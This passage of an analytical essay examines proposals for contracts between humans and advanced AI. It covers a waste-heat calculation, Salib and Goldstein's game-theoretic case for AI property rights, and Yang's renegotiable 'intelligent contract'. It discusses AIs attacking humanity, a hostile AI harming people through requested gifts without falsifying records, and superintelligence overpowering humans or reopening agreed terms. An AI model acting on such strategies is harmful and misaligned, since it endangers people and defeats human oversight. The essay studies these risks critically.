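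In Zhang's fusion example, waste heat from hundreds of fusion plants would warm the Earth by 2°C, which is too high by a factor of nearly a thousand. A plant that supplies one gigawatt of electricity releases roughly three gigawatts of heat, including the electricity, which also ends up as heat. Five hundred such plants would release 1.5 trillion watts, or about 0.003 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres. At a typical estimate of 0.8°C of eventual warming for each extra watt per square metre, the Earth would warm by a little over 0.002°C. If the plants replaced coal, they would slow global warming.

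Reaching 2°C would take more than 400,000 plants, or about 60 times the energy humanity uses today. Energy use would take around 200 years to grow that much at 2% a year, but only 43 years at 10%. A few hundred power stations would fall far short of that, but waste heat would become a real limit if AI caused explosive growth that lasted for decades.

The broader worry, which doesn't depend on the heat calculation, is that inventions could cause immediate trouble by arriving too quickly, even if each was good in itself. If a treatment stopped people from dying of old age, pensions and inheritance would need new rules, and countries could no longer rely on old age to remove dictators. A brain-computer interface would put someone else's software very close to its users' thoughts. Governments can take years to agree on one pension reform, and here they would face several larger changes at once.

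This scenario is a problem for the civilization contract because 1.0 never breaks it. 2.0 would find a record of gifts that humans asked for and then misused. A hostile 1.0 could choose this method because it wouldn't have to falsify any history. To rule this out, the contract would need a duty of care as well as a ban on killing. 2.0 would then have to judge whether 1.0 should have refused a request, which is much harder to determine from a record than whether a massacre took place.

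### Contracts based on mutual gain

Salib and Goldstein look for a reason to cooperate in the present. They propose that AIs with human-level abilities and goals of their own should get the basic private rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI might then invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes.

They start from a situation where the law gives AIs no rights and owners can delete them at will. Each cell below gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second. The numbers are illustrative.

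| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though each could have had 3,000. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted doesn't reliably solve this on its own, because it makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off. In one version of the model, moving 1,500 from humans to AIs is enough to keep the peace. But if the payoff for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, no transfer works, because any transfer large enough to make AIs obey leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone.

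Trade is different because it creates value. In the model, an enforceable deal gives each side only 3, but the two sides can keep making deals, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force. Courts can enforce these deals because each one is small.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people and AIs may place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only when the discounting is mild. If each deal is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, an endless series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. That condition is easy to meet with thousands of deals a day, but with one deal a year both sides would need near-perfect patience. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome even when trade is possible,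 because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. The two sides therefore need some confidence in each other before trade can build more.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade has this effect among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither group was vastly more capable than the other. The proposal also leaves out "high-power" AI systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it, and Zhang's problem begins with such a system.

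Salib and Goldstein think that trade could continue after AI surpasses humans, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 from an hour of computing time spent on drug design, and a person would do an hour's worth of the AI's bookkeeping for $200. The AI should hire the person, even if it is the better bookkeeper. This works while computing power is scarce. It doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on, and a strong enough AI might gain more by taking the land and energy those people use. If Zhang is right that AI will take 99% of jobs, humans will soon have little to sell, and trade will give AI the least incentive to cooperate when humans most need it.

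The two contracts could still complement each other. Years of ordinary deals would give 2.0 a record of real promises that 1.0 had kept or broken, which a fictional contract can't provide. They would also give people practice in bargaining with AIs while courts can still settle disputes.

Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, cares less about enforcement. In *Superintelligence*, Yang and Zhou (2024) argue that a contract with a superintelligence should do more than set limits. It should be a relationship in which both sides shape and come to understand each other, and it should consider the fate of machines as well as humans. Yang developed the idea in a later report, which argues that a fixed checklist of risks won't be enough because the main danger lies in how the relationship between humans and machines changes, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's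 *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026). The report proposes an "intelligent contract" that all parties can always renegotiate on an equal footing.

Humans would lack equal footing. If a superintelligence can reopen the terms whenever it likes, and humans can't refuse, the right to renegotiate mostly benefits the machine. It would also make betrayal harder for Zhang's 2.0 to recognize, since 1.0 could say that the parties had changed the deal. In *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, Wang and Ma use game theory and evolutionary theory to argue that humans and AI could live together in a stable symbiosis, but the possibility of such a society doesn't explain why the stronger side would choose it.

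Yang's approach does have an advantage in the technological explosion, where nobody attacks and the problem is that people agreed to something before they understood it. A contract they could reopen would let them ask for fusion now and immortality later, or give back a technology that was doing harm. This would work only if the machine waited for an answer and people could give up something they already depended on.
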